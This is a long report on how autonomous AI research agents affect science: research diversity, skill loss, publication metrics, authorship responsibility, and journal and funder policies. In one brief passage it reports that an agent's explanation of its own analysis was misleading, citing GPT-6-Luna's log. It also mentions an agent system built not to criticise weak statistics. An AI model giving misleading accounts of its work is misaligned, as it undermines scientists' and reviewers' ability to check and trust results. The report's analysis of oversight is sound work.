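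The two studies are compatible, because AI papers can be narrower than others and still be too few to narrow the literature as a whole. That could change if agents start to write a large share of it.

### The monoculture argument

In a 2024 Nature paper, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett argued that AI could lead to a "monoculture" of science. Sachs explains the comparison with farming, where planting a single crop usually raises profits but also increases the risk from pests and disease. In science, the equivalent of a pest would be an error that everyone's tools share.

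Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) argue in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* that scientists who use an AI tool adopt, often without noticing, its builders' choices about how to define a question, which sources to search and how to rank the results. If many teams use the same tool, each may believe it has searched widely when all have searched the same area. Messeri and Crockett call this an "illusion of exploratory breadth". They expect such tools to favour questions that researchers can answer with numbers over those that depend on local detail.

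In *Doing more but learning less* (2024), a report from Yale University, Crockett also says that replacing people's diverse standpoints with AI tools would undo progress towards including more perspectives in science.

An AI research agent could narrow science further than an ordinary tool because it can choose the question as well as the method. The AI Scientist tends to repeat itself, so if a thousand laboratories asked it for ideas in the same field, they would probably get far fewer than a thousand different ones.

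Fazelpour and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation. Each research team has to make $N$ yes-or-no decisions, such as which animal model to use or which drug candidates to screen. The quality of its overall strategy $d$ is

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i\big(d_i; S(d_i)\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the payoff from decision $i$, and $S(d_i)$ is the set of $K$ other decisions that affect it. If $K$ is zero, a team can improve each decision separately and reach the best strategy. If $K$ is large, it can get stuck with a mediocre strategy that no single change improves. A varied community copes better, because teams get stuck in different places and can copy whichever is doing best.

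In the simulation, an AI system that gave everyone the same advice helped only when the decisions it advised on were largely separate from the rest and scientists relied on it only moderately. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Advice tailored to each team's other decisions helped in a much wider range of cases. So the argument is coherent, at least in a simplified model, but the harm depends on how people design and use the tools.

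Real agents have shown more variety than the argument might suggest. In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex matched the diversity of methods among human teams, and that Claude Code exceeded it. No agent's analysis was identical to any human team's. But Codex used the same basic type of regression in 95% of its runs. The researchers also supplied the question and the data, so the test cannot show whether agents would all choose the same questions.

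### Could agents make neglected questions cheap to study?

The strongest reply to the monoculture argument is that agents could make research cheaper and faster. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that scientists leave many promising ideas alone because they cannot justify the time and money. If an agent can test a side hypothesis in an afternoon, far more ideas become worth testing. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* gives the example of treatments for diseases too rare to justify a major investment today. A laboratory that can run only five projects will tend to choose safe ones, but it would have room for some odd ones if it could run 500.

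AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, offers a partial test of whether AI changes which questions scientists study. Its predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins became freely available in July 2021. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that basic research on proteins without a known structure then rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one, but they found no such shift in early drug development. Only about 8% of the proteins in the main comparison already had a structure worked out by experiment, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

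Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied the experiments that determine protein structures and found a less encouraging result. Among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicted well, follow-up experiments on those with known structures rose by 64%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Structures with a new kind of fold became less common.

The findings probably differ because the two pairs of researchers counted different things. A biologist who needs only a predicted structure can now get one for free, which makes a neglected protein easier to study. Solving a structure by experiment can still take months or years and cost $100,000–300,000, and laboratories continued to concentrate on well-studied proteins. Mohnen and Gans point out that this also affects future AI, which will learn from the experiments scientists choose to do now.

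The reply therefore works best for AI research agents where the data already exist and nobody has had time to use them. The Transmitter mentions an archive of more than 1,000 neuroscience datasets that scientists have used relatively little. An agent could combine dozens of them at low cost. It could do much less for a disease with 50 known patients and hardly any records, because analysis does not produce new measurements.

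Scientists also need access to the agents. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that governments may have to subsidise computing power so that researchers in all regions can use the agents. Otherwise, the agents may mostly make it easier to study questions that matter to well-funded laboratories.

The effect could also change as agents improve. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Gans in which weak or moderately capable AI makes familiar problems easier, so scientists do more incremental work. They turn to more novel questions only when the AI is capable enough. If so, evidence from older tools would be a poor guide to the effects of strong agents.

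### Learning by doing routine work

Someone still has to recognise which neglected questions are worth asking, and scientists learn that judgement largely on the job. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how junior researchers acquire it by reading papers, writing code, preparing samples, inspecting data and drafting manuscripts. These seemingly routine tasks teach tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down. If agents take them over, a laboratory gets its results sooner, but its students miss the practice. The harm may not appear until years later, when those students have to supervise agents themselves.

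*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) gives the example of difference-in-differences, a method used in social science to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing two groups over time. If employment rises by five percentage points in a region with a new policy and by three in a similar region without it, the method credits the policy with two points. The estimate is valid only if employment in the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Students can learn to notice when an agent misapplies the test for parallel trends by working through such cases by hand, but not just by learning to run the software.

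*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that people learn a discipline by struggling with a poor first draft or a program that will not run. Students who copy an AI's output lose the benefit of that struggle, though questioning the output preserves some of it. The paper adds that copying is the rational choice for a doctoral student who is short of time and money and has no guidance from the university.

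Some physicists see an opportunity instead. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) says that programming now takes so much of particle physics students' time that it distracts them from learning physics. If agents wrote most of the code, students could spend more time developing physical intuition, asking good questions and deciding whether a result is trustworthy. They would still have to understand and check the code.

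People disagree about whether someone can learn to check an analysis without having built many. One compromise is to keep some of the old work as exercises. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that students run experiments and reproduce known results even when a model can predict the outcome, much as schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived.

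Many PhD students seem reluctant to let AI do the central parts of their work. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed a 2025 Nature survey of 3,785 students, 53% of whom used AI daily or weekly. The largest group, 44%, was fairly comfortable using it to track and summarise the literature but much less comfortable using it to write, analyse data or design experiments. Another 34% were uncomfortable with all of these uses, and only 16% were broadly comfortable. The students volunteered, so they may not be typical, and they answered in May and June 2025, before AI models improved late that year.

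AI agents may also leave fewer training places for junior scientists. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, 31% fewer than the 2.89 in other teams. They had only 11% fewer established scientists. This is another correlation, and the junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead projects. But if agents allow laboratories to manage with fewer students, the next generation of experts will be smaller, even if it is well trained.

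### The evidence on skill loss

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes the study closest to the training argument, a trial by the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Engineers who had used AI did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill needed to check an agent's work.

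Experienced people can lose skills as well. The same article reports on specialists in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before they had an AI system to point out such growths. In the three months after they got it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. Something else may have changed between the two periods, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

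Carnegie Mellon University's *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* reports that people who had an AI assistant for about ten minutes solved fewer problems once they no longer had it. The drop was largest among those who had asked it for direct solutions, which fits the distinction between questioning an AI and copying from it.

The psychologists Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think people are right to worry that AI will erode specific skills, but doubt that it will erode basic mental abilities as much. Those abilities are hard to change, and even deliberate brain training mostly improves performance only on the tasks people practise. A scientist who relies on an agent for statistics would therefore be more likely to get worse at statistics than at thinking in general.

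These studies make it plausible that students who delegate their analyses to AI will learn less about those analyses. But none of the studies followed scientists through years of training, so the long-term effect on research is still unknown.

### Why counting papers becomes a worse measure

Students have less reason to learn slowly if employers reward fast output. The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* describes PhD students who feared that nobody would have the patience to let them develop at their own pace once others used AI to produce one result after another. Universities have long judged researchers by publication counts, grants and citations because these are easy to measure. Requarth calls them markers of "production, not progress".

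A paper count is a rough guide to ability as long as papers take similar amounts of work. Suppose one candidate would write four papers in two years without AI, and another would write two. If only the second uses a tool that triples output, as the gap in the Hao study might suggest, the second overtakes the first with six papers. Requarth also cites a study that linked LLM use to as many as 60% more manuscripts. With that increase, the second candidate would have about three papers, still fewer than the first, so the count would mislead only when candidates were closer together.

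AI research agents could make papers a much weaker sign of a scientist's ability than they already are. At the reported cost of $1,120 per FARS paper, a candidate could add ten papers to a publication list for $11,200 without doing any of the research. Selective venues would probably reject most of them, since reviewers rated the FARS papers low. Counts that include preprints and workshop papers will therefore lose their value as a measure of ability sooner than counts of papers in selective journals.

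Citations are not a safe alternative, since scientists who use AI also receive more citations. A committee can also learn less from good prose than it used to. In the study Requarth cites, more complex writing was associated with a lower chance of publication among LLM-assisted papers, the opposite of the traditional pattern.

Researchers without secure jobs have the most to lose. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a simulation in which AI produces a surge of submissions. Early adopters gain at first, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone, and junior faculty at less prestigious institutions suffer most. In *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter, early-career geoscientists warn that researchers may feel forced into an "arms race" if others use AI carelessly to publish more. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI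 tools but only 27% thought they had adequate training in them.

The criticism of paper counts is more developed than the proposals for replacing them. Shah's *In defense of (human-led) science* (2026) calls for funders to value the process of research as well as its output, but that leaves open how to assess the process. The proposal to accept mentoring as a grant cost is more concrete, and promotion committees could also give credit for mentoring.

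The geoscientists' letter warns of researchers who cannot question or defend the claims in their own papers. That warning suggests another test, in which a committee could read three papers by each candidate and ask why they chose the question, what they tried and abandoned, and how they checked the agent's work. Records of those decisions would make the answers easier to verify.

Reading papers would take more time than counting them. At an hour per paper, reading three papers by each of 100 applicants would take every committee member 300 hours, while doing the same for a shortlist of five would take 15. The committee would still need a quick way to get from 100 applicants to five, and if it used paper counts for that, candidates who had published less because they took the time to learn might never reach the interview.

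## Who answers for AI-conducted research, and what do publishers now require?

A committee that asks job candidates to defend their papers assumes that the people named on a paper can answer for it. If an AI research agent chose the method, ran the analysis and wrote the text, perhaps nobody can. Almost all journals agree that the agent cannot be the author. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) compared 49 policies as they stood in October and found that 45 rule out AI authors, while the other four do not address the question. It is less clear who should be the author instead and how much that person has to understand.

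### The case against AI authors

Pennock, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini make the argument most fully in a review published online in *Frontiers in Genetics* on 15 September 2026. They start from the idea that an author takes responsibility for a paper as well as credit. If other scientists cannot reproduce the data, or suspect that someone faked an image, somebody has to answer them. The answer can matter a lot, for example when a regulator has approved a medical product based on a flawed analysis.

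The review distinguishes causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage, but few people would blame a child who cannot yet act on moral principles. They might blame the parent, who had a duty to watch the child. An AI research agent resembles the child, and the scientist who set it to work resembles the parent.

Pennock and his co-authors take the view that a moral agent must understand its duties and have an inner motivation to act on them. They see too little evidence that current AI systems have the traits this requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness or a capacity for guilt. They admit that philosophers disagree about this and that future systems may qualify.

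This is the most disputed part of the argument, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A journal needs an author who can appear before a misconduct inquiry and has something to lose if it goes badly. An AI agent has no job or career to lose, whatever its internal states. Many journals also require every author to approve publication, and approval means little from software that a user can prompt to approve anything.

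The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, holds that AIs cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for papers. The philosopher Levy (2024) disputes this reasoning in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. He agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper but argues that human authors in the sciences often can't either. In a large collaboration, the person who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis, and even the lead author may be unable to answer for the whole paper. Levy suggests that journals could drop responsibility as a criterion, keep it and substantially change who counts as an author, or ask each author to take responsibility only for their own contribution.

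Levy is right about large collaborations, but in one that works properly, someone can explain each part of the paper, even if no one can explain all of it. When an AI agent has done the work, there may be whole parts that no one can explain. A rule that each part needs a person who can answer for it would suit both cases. It is close to Levy's last option and would still keep AI off the author list.

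A harder objection is that some papers would have no eligible author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose criteria many journals follow, expects authors to contribute substantially to the research, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. Suppose a scientist gives an AI agent a topic and two weeks later reads the finished manuscript and changes a few sentences. She can approve the paper and accept accountability for it, but she has contributed too little to qualify as an author, and the agent that did nearly all the work cannot be accountable.

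Pennock and his co-authors reply that the scientist should have contributed more from the beginning. If it is too late for that, she can audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment, though they consider this less than ideal. Their reply is consistent, but it means that a journal should reject a study that an agent did almost alone, however good the study is.

Pennock's earlier article, *AI and Responsible Authorship*, described authorship as authorising a paper as a fair representation of the evidence, more than writing its text. On this view, who wrote the sentences matters less, but the author must know the evidence well enough to vouch for it.

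### When nobody understood the analysis

The review gives scientists who use AI research agents three duties. They must oversee the agent throughout the study, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They must disclose what it did, including whether it designed or ran the experiments, and give its name and version. After publication, they must remain accountable, which includes answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting errors and responding to allegations of misconduct.

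A doctor with the records of 3,000 patients might ask an AI agent whether a drug slows a disease. The agent picks a statistical model that she has never used, runs it and writes the paper. She finds the result plausible, checks the references, describes the agent's role in the methods section and submits. Two years later, another team discovers that the analysis counted patients who had dropped out of the study as if they had stayed well.

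The doctor has fully met the duty of disclosure. She can also do most of what accountability requires by handing over the code, replying to the other team and retracting the paper. But she cannot explain why the agent treated the missing patients as it did, and before anyone found the error she could not have said why readers should believe the result. She failed at oversight. If a student had brought her an analysis she couldn't follow, she would have sent the student to a statistician.

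Pennock and his co-authors recognise that researchers may not know every decision an autonomous agent made, but conclude that a person should still take responsibility. This guarantees that someone takes the blame, but not that anyone can explain the analysis, which matters more to a patient taking the drug.

Blame may also be hard to assign. US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. The review considers it reckless to use AI to conduct research without reviewing the output. But it also says that charging a scientist with misconduct committed by an agent would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on telling reckless use from merely negligent use. The doctor reviewed the output as far as she could, so she would probably count as negligent rather than reckless.

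She could ask the agent to explain itself, but she would have to check its explanation against the code, because such explanations can be misleading, as GPT-6-Luna's log was.

Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?* describes a stricter standard, proposed by a Professor Morgan-Thomas. She wants journals to care less about which tools researchers used and more about whether the researchers can defend their paper's claims, and by that standard the doctor was not ready to submit.

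Taken literally, this might be too strict, because scientists constantly use software whose workings they could not explain. But thousands of people have used a standard statistics package for the same job and had many chances to find its errors, whereas an agent writes its analysis once, for one paper. A workable rule would require a named person, not necessarily the lead author, to understand and check each analysis. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a similar idea, that research institutions may need specialists in validating AI's work.

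### What the rules say, and when they were written

Most of the main rules are older than the March editorial. Nature announced in January 2023 that it would not accept an LLM as an author and that researchers should document their use of one. *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*, an anonymous fact-sheet, quotes the announcement and dates COPE's position to February 2023. Science and its sister journals initially had a much stricter policy on LLM-written text but reversed it on 16 November 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026.

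Elsevier updated its policy in June 2026, and a summary of Springer Nature's policy is dated August 2026. These two policies are the most likely to be responses to the editorial, but neither company mentions it in its policy, and publishers had been revising such rules since 2023.

| Body | Date | AI as author | Disclosure | Prompts or logs | Papers written wholly by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
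| Nature and Springer Nature | January 2023; risk levels in a summary of August 2026 | Barred | Required, now including AI copy editing | Authors must declare prompts | AI should not write entire manuscripts |
| Science journals | November 2023; details as reported in 2026 | Barred | Required for drafting, translation and data analysis, but not for polishing language | Full prompt, under the 2023 rule | No separate rule reported |
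| Elsevier | Updated June 2026 | Barred | Required, except for basic spelling and grammar checks | Authors should keep them and supply them if asked | No sections without a real intellectual contribution from the author |
| ICMJE | January 2026 | Barred | Required in the cover letter and the paper | Not requested | No separate rule |
| COPE | February 2023 | Barred | Required | Not requested | No separate rule |

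**Springer Nature** sorts uses of AI into three levels of risk (*Springer Nature journal policies*, 2026). Green covers help that adds no new intellectual content, such as polishing language. Amber covers help that may influence the reasoning, such as recommending a statistical test, and requires a person to verify the result and disclose the use. Red, which is forbidden, covers uses that replace human judgement or that the author hides.

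A Springer Nature journal would have good grounds to refuse The AI Scientist's workshop paper even if the system's makers had submitted it with a full account of how the software wrote it. The company's core principles say that AI must not determine conclusions, and its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* adds that AI should not write entire manuscripts or interpret data. Some of the red examples would not apply to such a submission because they concern concealment, such as presenting an AI's hypotheses as a person's. An author who read only those examples might wrongly conclude that disclosure was enough.

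The levels also depend on judging in advance which tasks are harmless. Springer Nature puts data cleaning and the removal of duplicates in the green level, presumably because duplicates are easy to check for. Someone still has to check for them, though, and the training and test data in the workshop paper overlapped because nobody had removed the duplicates.

Springer Nature has become stricter about disclosing AI-assisted copy editing. An earlier version of its policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, said that authors did not need to declare it, but the current guidance says that they should. The August summary only encourages disclosure for polishing.

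**Elsevier** has separate rules for using AI in research and in writing. *Generative AI policies for journals* allows AI in study design, coding and data analysis if authors describe its use in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The manuscript, however, must reflect the authors' own analysis and interpretation. The doctor could therefore have let an agent run her statistics, but not interpret them. The policy mentions AI agents as tools for synthesising literature or finding research gaps, but does not discuss an agent that carries out a whole study.

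The clearest threat is in ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, which says that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances. It also bars authors from citing AI-generated material as a primary source, which would make it awkward for medical researchers to build on AI-written papers.

Manusights lists what the Science journals require authors to declare for each use of AI. If an AI drafts text, authors must name the model and version in the acknowledgements. If it analyses data or changes what their code does, they must describe this in the methods section. The list does not include the full prompt, which the 2023 rule required.

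AI-written papers are most likely to turn up at machine-learning conferences. ICLR's ban on purely AI-written papers and its disclosure rule, which Yanan Sui described, also came before the editorial, because submissions for 2026 were in by mid-October 2025. The NeurIPS requirement that people write most of the final text applied to its 2026 position-paper track. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned LLM-written text in its 2023 call for papers, except as part of an experiment, but a year later it let authors use such tools if they took full responsibility.

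### Should AI-written papers have their own venues?

Under these rules, a team that openly says AI wrote its paper has few places to send it. In November 2025, *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers* (Monperrus et al.) proposed a preprint server that explicitly accepts AI-written work. Each paper would name the model that produced it, the program built around that model, and any people who guided or checked the work.

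Software would assess the papers for novelty, correctness and relevance, and experts would read only the most promising. Each paper would include material that computers can check, such as code in computer science or protein structure files in biology, and would link each claim to its evidence. Monperrus argues that human reviewers can never keep up with AI's output, and that journals that resist AI authorship are therefore defending a system that is already failing.

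The proposal has an advantage over a ban because it gives people a reason to be open. Analemma did something similar on a small scale when it put the FARS papers online with their code and logs.

It does less for accountability. Naming an AI as a contributor gives readers no one to ask when a result looks wrong, and under this plan some papers would have no responsible person, though a label at least warns readers of that. A physicist who uses such a paper for ideas loses little if it is wrong, but a doctor should not base a treatment on it. Before anyone relies on a finding from the server, a person could reproduce it and publish the result in an ordinary journal under their own name, which would do much of what Pennock and his co-authors ask of an author who joins late.

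The filter is a weaker part of the plan because it could be as lenient and as easy to manipulate as other automated reviewers. Checks on code and data are more promising, though they work better in computer science than in fields that rely on laboratory evidence.

A separate server also wouldn't attract the people who cause most of the trouble. Those who need publications for a promotion would keep sending AI-written papers to ordinary journals without a label, because papers on an AI server would probably count for less. The server would help honest developers, but journals would still need a way to deal with unlabelled papers.

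### What should authors have to keep?

Several publishers now ask for a record of how authors used AI. Elsevier advises them to save their prompts, outputs and logs, and evidence of how they reviewed and edited the text. It expects them to provide this record if an editor asks. Springer Nature wants authors to declare the tool's version, the dates of use and the prompts.

Enago, a company that sells services to authors, describes a similar request in its blog post *It Was Never About How Capable AI Is. It’s About Who’s Accountable*. According to the post, Nature responded to The AI Scientist by calling on researchers to submit prompts and model responses as they would a dataset. The post does not say where Nature made this request. If it was in the March editorial, it is more specific than any request in the other two accounts.

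Prompts are useful but show only part of what happened. A reader of the prompt in the test by Gunsilius and colleagues would learn that the agent had been pressed to find something, but not how many analyses it had tried. The prompts built into an agent can matter more than anything the user types. A user of The AI Scientist who submitted only their own prompts would leave out the system's built-in instruction not to criticise weak statistics.

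Schaffner and Torgler want researchers to keep a fuller record as they work, covering important choices, rejected alternatives, validation decisions and the occasions when a person overruled the AI. The timing matters because an AI can write a convincing justification for any choice afterwards. For the same reason, Schaffner and Torgler suggest testing researchers' judgement by asking them how they would respond if assumptions changed or a replication failed.

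Scientists seem to want similar information for their own use. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on 2026 interviews with 17 scientists, says that someone who delegates an analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the results. Such a list would have helped the doctor, especially if it had included how the agent handled missing patients.

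Complete logs can be too long for anyone to read. The AI Scientist could make up to 57 attempts per experimental run, and the successful workshop paper came out of eight runs, or as many as 456 attempts in total. A one-page summary would help reviewers more, with the full logs available for software to check. It could include the number of ideas, runs and finished drafts, who chose between them, and why. This is practical, since Lu and colleagues already published such counts in their supplement. Reviewers can learn more about selection from their figure of 24 write-ups than from a general statement that the authors used AI.

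Pennock and his co-authors also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, like the ORCID identifiers that distinguish researchers with the same name. If an agent turned out to mishandle missing data, for example, other scientists could find every paper it had worked on. But agents change with every update, so the number would have to identify the exact version.

### Can publishers enforce their rules?

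So far, authors have mostly ignored the disclosure rules. In another post for Enago, Nair cites an analysis of more than five million papers. About 70% of journals had an AI policy, but in a set of 75,000 papers published since 2023, only 76 explicitly disclosed AI use. If only one in ten of the 75,000 had required disclosure, 7,500 should have included a statement, and the compliance rate would be about 1%. The true rate is uncertain because some policies exempt light editing, but only a very broad exemption would make 76 disclosures consistent with good compliance.

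Even a reliable detector of AI-written text would not solve this. Most journals allow authors to polish their language with an LLM, so the detector would flag human studies polished this way as well as studies that an agent conducted. Springer Nature also warns reviewers that some detection tools keep uploaded manuscripts and train on them, which would breach confidentiality.

Confidentiality rules also limit other checks. Elsevier forbids reviewers to upload any part of a manuscript, even to a private AI tool, so they could not run an LLM audit like the one Luo and colleagues tested. Elsevier's own staff, who already use AI tools for integrity checks, would have to run it. Springer Nature allows limited use of manuscripts in secure tools.

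Publishers are better at catching faults that leave evidence. Research Information's *Springer Nature expands use of AI across publishing workflows* reports that the company's tools flagged around 25,000 papers for possible problems such as manipulated images, fabricated text or fake references. They would not flag an AI-written paper with real references and plausible figures.

Enago's post concludes that disclosure rules are largely unenforceable and punish honest authors more than those who conceal their use of AI. The second problem is more serious. If reviewers think less of a paper because its authors mention using an agent, authors have a reason not to mention it and little risk in leaving it out.

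Random checks could change that. NeurIPS put the burden of proof on authors when it decided to request evidence of human work for some position papers. A journal could ask a random 5% of authors for their logs, whether or not they had declared any AI use. Someone with ten AI-written papers would have about a 40% chance of at least one check ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), compared with 5% for an author with one paper. A journal that published 1,000 papers a year would have to examine only 50 sets of records.

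Dishonest authors could ask an agent to invent the logs. Timestamped records from the AI provider would be harder to fake, but publishers would need the providers' cooperation. Researchers who had used no AI would need another way to show how they worked, such as drafts or lab notebooks.

Pennock and his co-authors don't think weak enforcement discredits the rules. Journals have never been able to tell reliably whether a professor or a paid writer wrote a paper, yet few people conclude that hiding the writer is acceptable. That is a good reason to keep the authorship rule. The comparison is less reassuring about disclosure, because readers depend on authors for information they cannot get any other way.

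### Nature's later position

Nature's May editorial appeared on the same day as three papers on AI systems for research. *Five Things (May 23, 2026)*, a blog post on AI in the life sciences, calls it "mostly anodyne until the closing paragraph". In that paragraph, the editors encourage scientists to explore what AI can do but also to speak up for their own importance, and add that "not every grant proposal need include an AI project". This appeal to scientists differs from the March editorial, which mainly addressed institutions, funders and publishers.

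One of the three papers shows how much AI-conducted work Nature will publish under human names. It describes Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that looked for treatments for an eye disease. According to the blog post, Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental directions, data analyses and main figures in the paper. Nature Asia reports that Robin's makers see it as a collaborator, with a scientist always involved.

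Readers of the Robin paper know what the AI did because that is the paper's subject. Readers of an ordinary paper on eye disease might not, even if the laboratory had used Robin in the same way. In its current guidance, Springer Nature tells authors not to let AI interpret data, with no exception for good results. The company will probably have to decide whether full disclosure is enough in such cases or whether the human authors must redo part of the analysis.

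The same issue of Nature carried a comment by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who warned in 2024 of a scientific monoculture. Its title describes the uncritical adoption of AI in science as "alarming" and calls for guard rails. Messeri and Crockett also argue that AI could deprive young scientists of the practice they need to supervise it, which would leave responsibility for oversight with people who cannot provide it.

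In June, Nature's editors wrote about mathematicians' rules for AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, leaves credit and responsibility with people. It asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. It also makes them responsible for finding the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result, and for saying so in the paper if they cannot trace it satisfactorily. This does more to protect people whose ideas an AI has reused than publishers' citation rules, which mostly concern whether references are real and accurate.

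The declaration also addresses results that nobody understands. Mathematicians can sometimes have a computer check every step of a proof, a guarantee that the doctor in the earlier example could not get for her statistics. Even so, the declaration suggests that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments when automated tools found them. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* links the rules to mathematicians' shock at an OpenAI result the month before. But the work began at a conference in Leiden in September 2025, so the rules were not a response to that result or to Nature's March editorial.

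At the start of September, Nature published *When AI does science, who is accountable for mistakes?* (2026) and an essay on the same theme, *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?* (Braun, 2026). Many journals already print a statement of what each author did, based on CRediT, a standard list of roles such as "software" and "formal analysis". Braun proposes a version called CRediT-AI, in which authors would also specify where AI had shaped those contributions, and people would remain responsible for every scientific claim. IHS, the Vienna institute where he works, says it is no longer enough to state that "AI was used".

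These pieces were more specific than the March editorial, but an essay by an outside researcher does not commit Nature to anything. Nature's own rules still require authors to describe AI use in the methods section and declare it at the end of the paper. If the doctor had filled in a CRediT-AI statement, it would have listed the agent beside "formal analysis", and an editor could have asked her who had checked the agent's work.

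## What have funders and universities done?

Funders can ask who will check an AI agent's work before a study starts and make funding conditional on a good answer, whereas journal editors can ask only after the study ends. So far, funders have mostly made rules about using AI to write or judge grant applications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the European Commission also address AI in the research that follows, but none of them discusses in detail studies that an agent conducts largely by itself.

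None of the policies described below from these three bodies, or from UK Research and Innovation or the European Research Council, cites the March editorial as a reason for acting. Several are older than the editorial.

### Writing applications with AI

In July 2025, NIH, the main public funder of medical research in the US, announced that it would accept at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The limit took effect with the 25 September 2025 deadline. It covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. NIH (2025) cited evidence that AI tools had enabled individual investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

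According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. The six-application limit therefore stops extreme cases but does little to reduce total demand. If AI helped every applicant submit two applications instead of one, NIH's reviewers would have twice the work and nobody would reach the limit.

NIH also refuses to consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are. It accepts AI help with "limited aspects" of an application, but the notice does not define "substantially". If NIH detects AI use after making an award, it may suspend or end the grant and refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases. NIH relies partly on detection software. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 100 of every 10,000 human-written applications, so NIH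 would need other evidence before punishing anyone. Both rules became standard terms of NIH awards in March 2026, through a revised policy statement that NIH (2026) said added no new material.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, is more permissive. Its policy *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, introduced in September 2024, allows applicants to use AI to develop hypotheses, analyse data or write an abstract. UKRI expects applicants to be open about these uses, but does not expect them to mention translation or polishing. They may not use AI to generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement", or use generative AI in interviews. Declaring AI use does not affect the assessment, and assessors must not speculate about whether an applicant used it.

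Suppose a biologist gets her hypothesis from an LLM, drafts the methods section with its help and then revises both. UKRI would consider her application but expect her to declare that she used the LLM. NIH might decide that the idea was not originally hers and refuse to consider the application, which gives her a reason not to disclose the LLM's role. UKRI's rule is more likely to produce honest disclosure, although it doesn't limit the number of applications.

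Other British funders have similar policies. In June 2026, seven organisations, including UKRI, Wellcome and the Royal Society, revised the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which dates from September 2023. They added examples of acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI and disclosed that they may process applications with secure AI tools, though people still make the final decisions.

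### Judging applications with AI

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, announced new guidelines for its reviewers on 24 March 2026, the day before the editorial. The guidelines are based on two principles: reviewers must not delegate the evaluation, and they must keep proposals confidential (ERC, 2026).

The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) applies these principles to nine questions a reviewer might ask. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language or to look up a proposal's topic. They may not use it to summarise a proposal to save time, even with a model that runs on their own computer and shares no data. They also may not ask an AI whether their review missed an important point, because the ERC considers deciding what is important part of the reviewer's job.

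That last ban is the hardest to defend. If an AI points out that a review never mentions the sample size, the reviewer can still judge how much the sample size matters, and might otherwise have forgotten to consider it. But a tired reviewer could easily accept every suggestion, and the ERC would have no way of telling which reviewers had done so.

The ERC has had a more relaxed position on applicants since December 2023, when it recognised that researchers regularly use AI to brainstorm, search the literature and revise text, and left them fully responsible for the proposal (ERC, 2023). NIH bars its reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques, and UKRI lets assessors use it only to refine their language. The Australian Research Council announced a revised policy on applications and assessment, effective 28 April 2026.

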